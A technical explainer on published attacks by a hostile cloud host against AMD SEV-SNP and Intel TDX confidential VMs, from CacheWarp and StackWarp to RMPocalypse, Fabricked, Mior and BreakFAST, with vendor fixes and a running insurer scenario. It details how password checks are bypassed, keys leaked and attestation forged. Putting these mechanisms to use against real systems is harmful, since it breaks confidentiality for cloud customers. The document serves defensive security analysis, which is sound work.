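When a program changes a value, the processor first stores the new value in its cache and copies it to main memory later, so memory holds the old value until then. The INVD instruction empties the caches without copying anything back, so any changes not yet copied are lost. INVD has very few legitimate uses, and AMD processors by default replace it with a safe version that saves the changes first, but the host could switch this replacement off.

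*CacheWarp* (Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues) shows that a malicious hypervisor can interrupt a confidential VM just after the VM writes a value, then run INVD. When the VM resumes, it reads the old value from memory. The memory encryption does not detect this because the VM itself once wrote the old value. The Reverse Map Table prevents the hypervisor from writing an old copy of a page into the VM's memory, but here the hypervisor writes nothing.

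The attack on sudo exploits an old value left in memory. Sudo is a Linux program that runs commands with full administrator rights, normally after asking for a password. It first looks up the user ID of whoever started it, say 1000, and writes it to a memory location that previously contained 0. If the hypervisor discards that write, sudo reads 0, the user ID of root, the Linux administrator account. Root does not need a password, so sudo runs the attacker's command.

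Discarding everything in the cache would crash the VM, because the cache also holds the VM's saved registers, which the processor verifies with a checksum. The hypervisor therefore first writes all changed data except its target back to memory, then discards only what is left. To stop the VM at the right moment, the hypervisor interrupts it after every instruction or every few instructions.

Discarded writes can also send a program back to an earlier point. When a program calls a function, it stores in memory the address where it should continue afterwards. If that write is discarded, the function returns to an address stored earlier. The researchers used this against OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to Linux servers over a network. OpenSSH looks up a hash, or scrambled copy, of the correct password, then hashes the password the visitor typed and compares the two. The attack made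 OpenSSH treat the hash of the visitor's password as the stored one. OpenSSH then hashed the same password again, found a match and let the visitor in.

The OpenSSH attack succeeded in all 10 attempts and the sudo attack in 99 of 100, but both ran on a processor with SEV-ES, which AMD did not design to prevent memory tampering. Only the RSA attack ran on SEV-SNP. It discarded writes at random moments, and 28 of 100 attempts produced a signature that revealed the key, while one crashed the system. The other two attacks would probably work on SEV-SNP too, though Zhang and colleagues did not demonstrate this. They argue that the flaw is the same and that SEV-Step provides the precise timing the attacks need.

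Intel processors were not vulnerable, because INVD causes an error on them whenever SGX is active, and TDX depends on SGX. AMD could take a similar approach. It issued microcode for its third-generation EPYC processors, the first with SEV-SNP, and the next generation already contained a fix. According to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3005*, AMD noted that the first two generations, which have only SEV and SEV-ES, would get no fix. Customers who still relied on those machines had no practical alternative. The researchers built a compiler that makes a program confirm every write, but the protected programs ran almost 200 times slower.

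### StackWarp: a shifted stack pointer

Several of the same researchers, from the CISPA research centre in Germany, disclosed an attack in January 2026 that also affects newer AMD processors. They found it by systematically testing internal processor settings that only privileged software can change, some of them undocumented. They flipped these settings one at a time on one thread of a core while a confidential VM on the other thread ran small tests with known answers. One undocumented control bit repeatedly made the VM's answers wrong.

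The bit switches the stack engine on and off. Programs store temporary values and return addresses in an area of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer contains the address of the latest entry. Adding an entry lowers the pointer by 8, and removing one raises it by 8. The stack engine keeps a running total of these changes so the core doesn't have to do a separate calculation for each entry.

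Both threads of a core depend on the same control bit, but the core does not coordinate them properly when the bit changes. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues describe the result as a shift that the attacker can freeze and later release. Suppose the hypervisor pauses the VM and runs its own code on the VM's thread. This code adds two entries to the stack, which should lower the stack pointer by 16. At that moment, the hypervisor uses the other thread to switch off the stack engine. The core stores both entries but does not lower the pointer, and the −16 remains in the engine. The hypervisor then resumes the VM, whose stack pointer is, say, 5,000, and switches the engine back on. The core applies the leftover −16 to the VM's pointer, lowering it to 4,984.

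The attacker chooses the size and direction of the shift, up to 640 bytes at a time on the tested processor. The VM itself then makes the error by using the wrong part of its own stack. Because the hypervisor does not read or write the VM's memory, neither the encryption nor the Reverse Map Table has anything to detect. Earlier attacks that injected interrupts into SEV-SNP VMs left signs that a VM could look for, but this shift causes no event that the VM can observe.

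Shifting the stack pointer by a few bytes can make a program accept a wrong password. For example, a program compares two passwords with a standard function that returns 0 if they match and another number if they differ. A second function converts this result to the program's own convention, in which 0 means "no" and any other number means "yes". If the attacker shifts the stack pointer just before the comparison returns, the program uses an older return address and skips the conversion. The program then treats a result of 7, which means the passwords differ, as "yes".

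The researchers demonstrated four attacks.

| Target | What the attacker needs besides host control | Gain | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA signing in an Intel library | A service in the VM that signs the same message twice | The private key | 49 of 100 |
| OpenSSH | A server that accepts passwords | Login without the password | 7 of 10 |
| sudo | An ordinary user's access to the VM | Administrator rights | 16 of 20 |
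| Linux kernel | A program running in the VM, and knowledge of where the kernel is in memory | Control of the kernel | 10 of 10 |

Failed attempts crashed neither the VM nor the host, so an attacker could try again. Each attempt took less than a tenth of a second on RSA and less than 8 seconds on OpenSSH or sudo. An attacker could also log in through the OpenSSH attack and then use the sudo attack to become root. A cloud company that did this to the insurer's VM could copy the decrypted model from inside it without changing the launch measurement. The insurer could block the OpenSSH route by not running a login server in the VM, but its other software would still be exposed to shifts.

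The kernel attack succeeded in every trial, but the team ran it on a Ryzen processor that, according to its own list of test machines, does not support SEV. The test made the kernel halt, which shows that an attacker can redirect the kernel's execution, but not that the whole attack works against an SEV-SNP VM.

The researchers found the flaw in the stack engine on all eight processors they tested, which cover every generation of AMD's core design from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* tracks it as CVE-2025-29943 and lists only the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which use Zen 3 to Zen 5, as affected. AMD probably declares the two oldest EPYC series unaffected because they lack SEV-SNP, so the flaw breaks no promise AMD made about them. Like Plundervolt, the flaw hardly matters on a server without a TEE. The team's search on an Intel server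 with TDX caused crashes but revealed no comparable flaw.

The researchers reported the flaw to AMD on 24 March 2025, and AMD released microcode for the affected server processors on 14 July. Server makers received the corresponding platform firmware between June and December 2025, depending on the series, and AMD published its bulletin on 15 January 2026. In February it added the microcode versions that customers should look for in attestation reports, so a verifier can now reject most unpatched machines.

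Turning off hyper-threading also stops the attack, because the hypervisor then has no second thread from which to change the bit. Ruiyi Zhang, the lead researcher, told The Hacker News that operators should consider doing this temporarily for VMs with particularly high integrity requirements, in addition to installing the updates. AMD has designed an option that keeps the second thread idle while an SEV-SNP VM runs, and the attestation report shows whether it is on. The researchers could not test it because Linux's standard hypervisor did not yet support it when they wrote. Software inside the VM cannot fully replace a fix. AMD's shadow stack, which keeps a second copy of return addresses, would stop the kernel attack but not attacks such as the one on sudo, which change data rather than return addresses.

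AMD and the researchers disagree about how serious the flaw is. On the industry's usual scale from 0 to 10, AMD scores it at 3.2 (low) under the older version of the rules and 4.6 (medium) under the newer one. Zhang and colleagues say that it fully breaks the integrity of SEV-SNP. The score is low partly because the attack requires administrator rights, which a hostile cloud company already has. AMD also assumed no loss of confidentiality and only a limited loss of integrity. That is defensible for the shifted pointer alone, but the researchers used the shift to recover a private key and log in without a password. CacheWarp had similar consequences but scored 6.5, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-20592* (2023), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The researchers' description is the better guide for a customer deciding how urgently to demand the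 update.

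## What a hostile host can read or inject while a confidential VM runs

A confidential VM can't run without its host, which decides when the VM gets processor time, which physical memory it uses and when it receives interrupts, the signals that make an operating system pause to handle an event. CacheWarp, StackWarp and Skyfall relied on flaws in particular processors. Other attacks mostly use the host's normal functions, but at moments or in combinations the designers did not expect.

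Hetzelt and Buhren identified this problem from AMD's published documents before any processor with SEV was available. In *Security Analysis of Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2016), they concluded that a host could replay earlier activity in the VM if it controlled the page tables and could inject interrupts, even without access to the VM's registers. They still considered the technology promising if AMD extended the hardware.

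### Page mapping and SEVered

The host keeps its own page tables for the second step of a VM's address translation because it has to divide memory among several VMs. The host can't read the VM's own tables, which SEV encrypts. The original SEV encrypted each page but did not check that the VM got back the page it had written.

*SEVered* (Morbitzer, Huber and colleagues, 2018) used this gap to make a web server send out the memory of its own VM. The host first finds where the VM's memory holds a file that anyone can download. It marks the VM's pages as absent, so that the first access to each one causes a page fault that the host has to handle. It then requests the file and records which pages the VM touches. Suppose the VM touches pages 3, 9, 20 and 31. A request for a different file touches 9, 20 and 26, which leaves 3 and 31 as candidates. A second request for the first file touches 9,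 12, 20 and 31, so the file must be on page 31.

The host then changes its own table so that page 31 leads to another part of the VM's memory, and requests the file again. The processor decrypts whatever is there with the VM's key, and the web server sends it to the attacker as if it were the file. The researchers repeated this to extract all 2 gigabytes of a test VM's memory without disturbing its operation. A one-page file yielded 79.4 kilobytes per second, so extracting the whole memory would take about seven hours. An attacker who only wants a key can be much faster, because the server probably accesses the key while answering a request. Finding the right page took at most 23 seconds on the two web servers they tested, even with about 50 other requests per second.

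The attacker must control the host, and the VM must run a public service, but the attacker needs no account in the VM. SEV-ES would not have stopped the attack, because the attack never uses the VM's registers. Morbitzer and colleagues considered software defences insufficient and proposed that the hardware store a hash tying each page's contents to its address. AMD instead introduced SEV-SNP's Reverse Map Table, which detects redirected pages. According to *SEV-Step* (2023), this ended the remapping attacks, although *RMPocalypse* (2025) described an attack on that table.

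SEV-SNP did not stop the host from tracking page faults. If the insurer's program kept cancer records on one group of pages and all other records elsewhere, the host could learn something about a patient's diagnosis without decrypting anything. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) reports that AMD leaves this problem to the software in the VM, which should avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. A host can also use page tracking to time many of the attacks described below.

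### Equal data gives equal ciphertext

The Reverse Map Table stops the host from writing to the VM's pages, but on most SEV-SNP machines the host can still read them in encrypted form. AMD encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks. The memory controller XORs each block with a tweak, a number derived from the block's physical address, before and after encryption. *CipherGuard* (2025) gives the formula as c = ENC(m ⊕ T(P)) ⊕ T(P), where c is the ciphertext, m is the data, T(P) is the tweak for address P, and ⊕ is XOR.

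In a toy version, each block is a single digit. The scheme adds the tweak, encrypts by multiplying by 3, and adds the tweak again, keeping only the last digit at each step. At an address with tweak 4, the data 5 becomes 9, then 7, then 1. At an address with tweak 1, the same 5 becomes 6, then 8, then 9, so equal data looks different at different addresses. But each address's tweak stays the same for as long as the VM runs, so the host sees a 1 every time the VM writes 5 to the first address. Encryption that repeats its output in this way is called deterministic.

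Suppose a signing program works through its secret key one bit at a time and stores the current bit at a fixed address, while the rest of that memory block stays unchanged. The host pauses the VM after each write and copies the block's ciphertext, getting A, A, B, A. The host can't decrypt A or B, but the third bit must differ from the other three, so the bits must be 0010 or 1101. A 256-bit key would also leave only two candidates, and the host can try both.

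Constant-time code can still leak secrets to a host that reads the VM's encrypted memory. Cryptographic programs often use a conditional swap, which runs the same instructions whether or not it exchanges two values. *Zebrafix* (2025) shows how the swap can reveal the secret bit that controls it. If the bit is 1, the values change places and both ciphertexts change. If it is 0, the program writes the old values back and the ciphertexts stay the same.

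*CIPHERLEAKS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used this leak to break the RSA and ECDSA signature code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library whose developers had already protected that code against timing attacks. The host watched the memory page where the processor saves a VM's registers each time the VM pauses. Because the processor always saved them at the same addresses, the host could build a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to register values it could work out from the known code. AMD responded by mixing a new random value into the registers at every save.

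That change protects only the saved registers. In a follow-up, *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP*, Li, Wilke and colleagues found that any page could leak, including the kernel's data and the working memory of ordinary programs. Tenable rates this general problem, CVE-2021-46744, as medium severity. On processors that let the host read ciphertext, software in the VM has to guard against these leaks. In *CipherH*, Deng, Li and colleagues found more than 200 places in three cryptographic libraries that could leak. Tools such as *Cipherfix* (2022) change programs so that equal data no longer produces equal ciphertext, but the modified programs run more slowly.

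### Heracles and ciphertext hiding

These attacks work only when a program writes the same value to an address more than once, or when the host already knows some of the values. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) removed this limit by letting the host test guesses. Cloud companies need to move VM pages, for example to combine scattered free memory into larger blocks. The host can't move an encrypted page on its own, so it has the PSP re-encrypt the page with the tweaks of its new location.

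The host can also put its own data into the VM, since the VM has to accept network packets. In the toy version, the host sends a packet containing the guess 5, which the VM stores at the address with tweak 1, where its ciphertext is 9. The host then has the PSP swap the page containing the guess with the one containing the secret. If the ciphertext at the address with tweak 1 is 9 again, the secret is 5. Otherwise the host sends another guess.

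A real block has 16 bytes and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try. The researchers looked for moments when the host already knows 15 of the 16 bytes. Sudo reads a password one character at a time into memory filled with zeros. After the first character, only one byte is unknown, and the host needs at most 256 guesses to find it. The host then knows that character when the second one arrives, so again only one byte is unknown. The researchers recovered a 16-character password in about 6.5 seconds, and the attack on sudo succeeded every time. They also recovered cryptographic keys and the cookies that keep users logged in to a website.

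Each swap took about a millisecond. An arbitrary byte took up to 2.5 seconds, mostly because the researchers had not optimised how they sent their guesses. The affected part of the VM is paused during this time. A user might notice the delay, but the cloud company could make it look like a network problem.

The Heracles team reported the attack to AMD in January 2025. In May, AMD published a specification that allows restricting the PSP's page-moving functions, but called this a new feature, not a response to the report. The researchers found that a separate copying engine can also move pages, and could not tell whether the restriction covers it. Limiting page moves is possible on existing machines but makes memory harder for a cloud company to manage.

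Ciphertext hiding, which AMD introduced with its Zen 5 server processors, addresses the problem more directly. When it is on, the hardware checks the host's reads of VM memory as well as its writes, which stops all attacks that use software to read ciphertext. It is off by default, and the researchers could not turn it on even though their Zen 5 processor indicated support. In 2026, Asad and colleagues described the leak as closed on current processors and wrote that a VM can require ciphertext hiding. The insurer should require it, because the leak remains on older processors and wherever the feature is off.

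Intel TDX returns zeros when the host tries to read a VM's memory. But its encryption, like AMD's, turns equal data at the same address into equal ciphertext, so both companies' products remain exposed to an attacker who can read the memory bus with physical equipment.

### Heckler: false interrupts

When an interrupt arrives, the kernel runs a short routine, called a handler, for that interrupt's number. A host has to deliver some interrupts, for instance to tell the VM that a network packet has arrived, but it can also deliver one for an event that never happened. Attackers had long used timer interrupts to pause a protected program and observe it. In *Heckler*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) instead looked for interrupts whose handlers change the program's data.

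A hostile host can inject interrupt 128, which older Linux programs used to request services from the kernel. The kernel returns its result in the same register that functions use for theirs. Suppose an attacker enters a wrong password in OpenSSH, the login program that CacheWarp and StackWarp also attacked. When the function that checks the password returns 0, meaning failure, the host injects interrupt 128. The kernel takes the 0 for a service request, rejects it, and writes the error code −4 into the same register. OpenSSH treats any value other than 0 as success and lets the attacker in. The attack worked on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, and it also bypassed sudo's password check.

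SEV-SNP let all 256 interrupts reach the VM, and 12 of them affected the test program. TDX blocked nearly all of the lowest-numbered ones, and only interrupt 128 had a visible effect. A host could also fake a division error on SEV-SNP. Some scientific programs respond to this error by replacing the faulty number with a special value and continuing, which let the researchers change the results of statistical programs without touching their memory.

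A Linux update stopped the attack through interrupt 128 on both products. As of March 2024, the other interrupts were still a problem on AMD processors.

### WeSee: the guest's handler copies its own secrets

A confidential VM sometimes has to give the host data. The host reads an ordinary VM's registers whenever the VM needs a service from it. SEV-ES and SEV-SNP encrypt those registers, so AMD added an exception called #VC. When the VM executes an instruction that needs the host's help, the processor raises #VC inside the VM. The VM's handler looks up the reason, copies only the necessary values to an unencrypted page shared with the host, waits for a reply, and copies the reply back into the VM.

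Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) found in *WESEE* that the host could inject the #VC exception itself and supply a false reason for it. Suppose a program has just loaded the secret 7291 into a register to compare it with a visitor's input. The host injects #VC and gives a hypervisor call as the reason. The handler then copies 7291 to the shared page, where the host reads it. The host can also return 1111, which the handler writes to the register, so an attacker who entered 1111 passes the check.

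This gives the host one register. To reach the rest of the kernel's memory, the host gives a device write as the reason for the exception, which makes the handler copy data from the address in a pointer. The host injects more exceptions while the handler runs to change the pointer and skip the handler's safety checks. Each memory read or write took 34 injected exceptions, and the researchers managed about nine reads per second. They used these operations in three case studies on a fourth-generation EPYC processor with SEV-SNP.

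| Target | What the host did | Gain | Injected exceptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS keys of a web server | Read the keys from kernel memory | Decryption of recorded traffic between the server and a visitor | 288 | 6 seconds |
| Firewall rules | Replaced the kernel's packet filter with code that accepts everything | Access to a VM whose rules blocked all traffic | 238 | 2.6 seconds |
| Root shell | Replaced the code that handles incoming ping packets | A command line with full administrator rights and no password | 2,891 | 11 seconds |

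The researchers could steal the keys for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, from the kernel because the web server had passed encryption to the kernel for speed. In the insurer's case, the same theft would expose health records travelling to and from the VM. The root shell would also expose the model. Because the shell accepted network connections without a login, a host that used this attack could open the VM to people who previously had no access to the server.

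Like StackWarp, the attack leaves the launch measurement unchanged. It needs less precision than CacheWarp because the host can time its injections using page faults alone.

Schlüter and colleagues reported WeSee to AMD in October 2023, and AMD wrote a Linux update that makes the handler check which instruction really caused the exception. The update prevents the host from running its own code in the kernel, but 8 bytes, half the length of a 128-bit key, can still leak. The handler copies a register to the shared page before it completes the check. The VM may then shut itself down, but the host already has the data.

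The researchers wanted AMD to block injected #VC exceptions in microcode, because a host has no legitimate reason to send one. As far as they knew, AMD considered WeSee a software bug. SEV-SNP processors already had modes that restrict which interrupts the host can inject, but Linux could not yet use them at the time. Protection therefore depended on the customer's kernel. Enarx, another system for confidential VMs, was not vulnerable because its handler already checked the instruction. The developers of Google's Oak had to add this check.

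The Linux handler had a similar weakness on both AMD's product and Intel's TDX, but the researchers could exploit it only on AMD's. TDX hardware prevents the host from injecting the corresponding exception. The host also can't choose a false reason for the exception, because the VM gets the reason from the TDX module, trusted Intel software that runs between the host and the VM.

### One instruction at a time

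Many of these attacks need the host to stop the VM at an exact point. The host can do this by setting a timer to interrupt the VM just after it resumes, when it has completed only one instruction. Researchers call this single-stepping, and *SEV-Step* provides a ready-made tool for it on SEV-SNP. If the timer goes off too early, the VM makes no progress and the host tries again, but if it goes off too late, the host misses an instruction. In the Heracles tests, the best timer setting advanced the VM by exactly one instruction in 88% of attempts, by none in 12%, and by two in only 12 of nearly 2.8 million attempts.

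A hostile host can sometimes learn a secret just by counting the instructions a program runs. If the program runs 20 instructions for a 0 bit and 30 for a 1 bit, counts of 30, 30, 20 and 30 reveal the bits 1101.

*CounterSEVeillance* (Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2025) combined single-stepping with performance counters, which processors provide to help developers find out why a program is slow. One counter records how often the program jumps to another part of its code. If the count rises during a step, the host knows that the program took a branch, even when both branches contain the same number of instructions. The attack recovered the secret from which a login system generates one-time passwords. The secret leaked through the code that converts it from text to binary, which developers would not usually protect as carefully as an encryption routine.

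Gast and colleagues conclude that moving a whole VM into an environment with a hostile administrator increases the attack surface, because so much of the VM's code was never checked against such an administrator. ANSSI makes the same point. Only an attacker who controls the host can use this larger surface. Asad and colleagues list side channels among the attacks outside SEV-SNP's threat model, so the customer has to avoid instructions and memory accesses that depend on secrets. This is feasible for a small cryptographic library but very difficult for an entire operating system.

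### Intel's countermeasures in TDX

Intel tries to prevent single-stepping in TDX. The host can enter a VM only through the TDX module, which checks how long the VM ran before an interrupt stopped it. If the time is suspiciously short, the module switches to a prevention mode, in which it resumes the VM several times before returning control to the host. The host can then no longer stop the VM after a single instruction.

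*TDXdown* defeated both parts of this defence. The researchers distorted the module's measure of elapsed time, so it did not detect the stepping. They also found that the prevention mode leaks information, because the module leaves a trace in the processor's cache each time it resumes the VM. By counting these traces, the host learns how many instructions the VM has executed. This technique, called StumbleStepping, gives the host less control than stopping after each instruction, but the researchers still used it in a complete attack on the cryptographic library wolfSSL.

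Intel's researchers had separately found another way around the original defence, according to the talk *Improving Side-Channel Protections for Intel TDX*. Intel then strengthened the TDX module, and version 1.5.06 stopped all single-stepping attacks known at the time. *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) later presented new techniques that could single-step TDX despite these changes, as well as a new attack on its caches.

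The cache attack times an instruction that removes data from the caches. The instruction takes a different amount of time depending on whether the data was there, which shows whether the VM has recently used a particular piece of memory. Earlier versions of this attack required memory that attacker and victim shared, but Rauscher and colleagues could target any location in the VM. They recovered an AES key after observing 8,986 encryptions by a program that looked up values in tables. Most current software uses the processor's built-in AES instructions instead and would not leak in this way. Combining the cache attack with single-stepping is more worrying, because it revealed a one-time-password secret after a single run.

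Google's review of TDX 1.5 describes the protections that TDXdown and TDXploit bypassed as defence in depth, an additional layer rather than the main barrier. The attacks did not give the host direct access to decrypted memory, so TDX's basic isolation held. But a customer whose program leaks a key through its timing still loses the key. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) notes that most deployments exclude such side channels from their threat model and leave them to application developers, who lack practical tools even to measure how much their programs leak.

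## Corrupting AMD's page-ownership table while the server starts

SEV-SNP checks every access to a VM's memory against the Reverse Map Table (RMP) to stop a host from redirecting or overwriting the VM's pages. A host that can alter the table can do both. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published five attacks that break this protection. Three exploit the short period during startup when the chip first fills in the table.

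### How the table protects itself

The RMP is stored in the server's main memory and has one entry per page. Whenever a core accesses a page, the hardware checks that page's entry and blocks the access if the owner or the recorded address does not match.

Network cards and GPUs can read and write memory without going through a core. If only the cores checked the table, a host could use a network card to copy a VM's pages. Asad and colleagues explain that the IOMMU, a unit between the devices and memory, therefore checks the table too. It normally limits devices to the hypervisor's pages and those that a VM has shared.

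The table also protects the memory it occupies. Suppose a server has 100 pages, numbered 0 to 99, and the table fills the last two. Page 98 contains the entries for pages 0 to 49, and page 99 contains those for pages 50 to 99, including the table's own two pages. If the hypervisor tries to write to page 99, the hardware blocks the write because of the entry for page 99.

AMD uses entries in the page-ownership table to protect the rest of the table, but before SEV-SNP starts, the table is blank and the hypervisor can write to it freely. Schlüter and Shinde (2025) call this a Catch-22. AMD therefore has the PSP, its separate security processor, write the first entries. Until the PSP finishes, other barriers have to keep everything else away from that memory, especially the main cores, which run the hypervisor.

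### RMPocalypse

Schlüter and Shinde found that the hypervisor could get past those barriers and write to the table while the PSP was setting it up. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a single 8-byte write was enough. One write is enough in the toy server because a hypervisor that changes entry 99 to permit its own writes can then change everything on page 99, including entry 98. Changing entry 98 lets it write to page 98, which holds the entries for all other memory.

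According to SecurityWeek, the researchers used the flaw to switch on debug mode in a production VM, fake its attestation, restore an old copy of its saved registers and inject code. *RMPocalypse* describes the attack as affecting every AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP. It worked on all three core designs with that support, Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. AMD announced in October 2025 that it had sent patches to server makers.

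### Fabricked: writes that never arrive

A modern server processor consists of several small chips in one package. AMD connects them with its Infinity Fabric, which carries each memory request to its destination. Some addresses refer to main memory and others to devices such as a USB controller, so the fabric needs routing rules for both.

The PSP starts before the main cores and apparently sets and locks the rules for main memory. It then starts a main core, which runs the boot firmware. This firmware sets the rules for devices, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices are on the board. It should then send the PSP a request to lock these rules too.

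AMD treats the boot firmware as hostile, but SEV-SNP still depended on it to make that request. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde removed the request from a test server's firmware. The PSP never checked whether the lock was in place, so SEV-SNP started anyway.

The researchers found that the fabric checks the PSP's memory requests against the device rules first, and uses the memory rules only if no device rule matches. Device rules can therefore affect the PSP's access to a table in main memory, though they should not. The fabric ignores the device rules when a main core requests memory.

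Suppose addresses 0 to 9,999 lead to main memory and the table begins at 9,800. The hypervisor adds a device rule that sends addresses 9,800 to 9,999 to a place where no device responds. When the PSP writes the first entry to address 9,800, the fabric follows the device rule and the write never reaches main memory. A core that looks up the same address still reads main memory and gets whatever the hypervisor put there earlier.

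The PSP then reports that startup has succeeded, and the hypervisor restores the original rules. The entries that should protect the table itself now allow the hypervisor to write to it. The PSP had checked that the table was in main memory and did not overlap with any device, but it used its own memory map, which did not reflect the changed rules.

The attacker needs control of both the hypervisor and the boot firmware, but no physical access. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker, which may stop an intruder who has taken over a hypervisor but would not stop a cloud company that designs its own boards, as several do.

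### From a writable table to the model

The PSP keeps a page of information about each VM, including the launch measurement and a bit that shows whether debug mode is on. It encrypts this page with a key that it replaces at every boot. But only the RMP keeps the hypervisor from overwriting the page, since encryption does not prevent writes.

In debug mode, the PSP will decrypt or write to any part of a VM's memory for the hypervisor. A customer's verifier rejects a VM that starts with debug mode on, so the attacker waits until the VM has passed this check. The hypervisor can then change the encrypted 16-byte block that contains the debug bit. It lacks the key, so it can't choose the new value, but the block decrypts to essentially random data, which gives the debug bit an even chance of being on. If the bit is still off, the hypervisor tries again.

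Each attempt has a one-in-two chance of success, so an attacker should need two on average. Schlüter and colleagues needed an average of 1.97 attempts over 1,006 experiments, with an average duration of 1.59 milliseconds. The VM could not detect the failed attempts. In the insurer's case, the cloud company could wait until the insurer had sent its key and the VM had decrypted the model, then read the model from memory. The idea of attacking the debug bit came from an earlier review of SEV-SNP by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws.

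Forging a report is even simpler because the attacker does not have to guess. The hypervisor first starts the insurer's genuine software and copies the encrypted measurement. It then starts a tampered version and pastes the copy over the new measurement before the VM requests its report. The PSP signs the report, so the insurer sees AMD's valid signature and the expected measurement. The forgery worked every time. The attacker never obtains the attestation key, whereas other attacks, such as the one on third-generation EPYC chips in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), extract AMD's signing secrets.

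The researchers replaced the measurement in the attestation report but not the firmware version. A verifier that requires the patched firmware should therefore still reject an unpatched machine, even if the measurement looks right.

Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025 and published it in April 2026. AMD tracks it as CVE-2025-54510. The researchers point out that disclosing such flaws is difficult because cloud companies are the suspected attackers, but they must hear about a flaw before their customers do so that they can install the fix.

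### Mior: a graphics card in place of memory

In Fabricked, the PSP's writes never reached memory. The PSP would have detected this if it had read its entries back through the same route, because the fabric returns all 1s for a read from an empty address. Mior, which an ETH Zurich team including some of the same researchers disclosed in November 2026, bypasses this kind of check.

The team redirected the PSP's requests to the memory of a graphics card that the team controlled. In the toy example, the PSP writes an entry to address 9,800, and the card stores the entry and returns it when the PSP reads that address. *Mior* (2026) explains that this lets startup pass the PSP's checks while critical protections in main memory remain unset. The researchers used a card because they believe the PSP reads the values back, but they have not confirmed that it does.

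The Hacker News reports that part of the real table stayed blank, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could then switch on debug mode and use the PSP to read and change a VM's memory. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. In a second test, the team gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one.

The perfect success rate shows that the attack is reliable on the chip tested, an EPYC 9135, but the result cannot be generalized to other models. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be affected, but they had no machine of either type whose boot firmware they could change to test this.

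Like Fabricked, Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware. It also requires a suitable device, which is a small obstacle on a server rented for AI because the server already contains GPUs. Ciphertext hiding, the option that stops the host from reading encrypted memory, did not prevent either result. In debug mode the PSP decrypts the memory, so the hypervisor doesn't need to read the ciphertext.

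AMD lists corrected SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026. As of 13 November, it planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December and to fix embedded chips later.

### BreakFAST and Staleus

BreakFAST switches off one of the units that check the table, leaving the table itself intact. It targets the chip's internal control registers, which hold settings for components such as the IOMMU. The chip ranks requests to these registers by trust, from level 0 for the PSP to level 7 for the hypervisor's code and for devices. It ignores the hypervisor's attempts to change the important registers.

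In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde had the PSP make the changes. This is a confused deputy attack, in which a trusted program uses its own authority to carry out an attacker's request. The hypervisor starts its own VM with debug mode allowed, which is legitimate. Before asking the PSP to copy a page of data into that VM's memory, it moves the address range of an internal component to overlap the destination. The PSP checks the destination and finds ordinary memory, but the chip delivers the data to the component, at the PSP's level of trust.

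The most useful component was FASTREG, which is undocumented. It exposes 1 megabyte of the control registers' 4-gigabyte address space at a time, and a setting in a companion component determines which megabyte. The researchers could reach any control register by having the PSP change that setting and then write through FASTREG. They used only publicly documented registers because the others might control parts such as voltage regulators, and writing to them could damage the machine.

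They then switched off the IOMMU's table checks. The table still restricted the main cores but not devices, so an ordinary gaming graphics card could read and write protected memory. The team used the card to overwrite the same page of VM information as in Fabricked. Switching on debug mode took an average of 2.04 attempts and 3.2 milliseconds over 100,000 trials, and replacing a measurement took about 1 millisecond.

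The researchers paused the VM during the debug attack and restored the original page afterwards, so a customer who later requested a new report would see debug mode off. Only the pause might reveal the attack, and VMs also pause in normal operation.

Staleus, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, makes the PSP and the main cores read different values from the same memory. Processors normally keep memory coherent, so when one part of the chip changes a value, the other parts read the new value even if it is still in a cache. Bridges in AMD's chips translate between the PSP's request protocol and the fabric's, and their settings affect how the chip handles those requests. The attack misuses these settings to break coherence between the PSP and the cores.

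*Staleus* (2026) reports that a malicious hypervisor can then forge critical information about a VM and gain read and write access to all of its memory. The VM may already have fully passed attestation. For the insurer, the result is the same as with Fabricked.

### Separate fixes for a shared weakness

RMPocalypse, Fabricked, Mior and BreakFAST all gave the attacker debug mode and forged reports, but the researchers tested them on different ranges of chips.

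| Attack | What the attacker controls | Tested on | Also considered affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 | EPYC Embedded chips, according to AMD |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and boot firmware | One Zen 5 chip | Zen 3 and Zen 4, for which AMD lists fixes |
| Mior | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a device such as a graphics card | One Zen 5 chip | Zen 3 and Zen 4, according to the researchers |
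| BreakFAST | Hypervisor and a device that can access memory directly | One Zen 4 and one Zen 5 chip | No others named by the researchers |

The listing for Fabricked, from Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, suggests that the older chips share the flaw, although nobody has published a test on them. The researchers had no suitable motherboard for those chips and did not try the attack on rented cloud servers because faulty firmware could have left a machine unable to start.

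Schlüter and colleagues proposed two remedies for Fabricked. The PSP could close one route to the table by making sure that the routing rules are locked before it starts SEV-SNP, and then rebuilding its map of memory. The fabric could also send the PSP's requests for main memory to main memory, as it already does for the cores, which would remove the behaviour that made the route useful.

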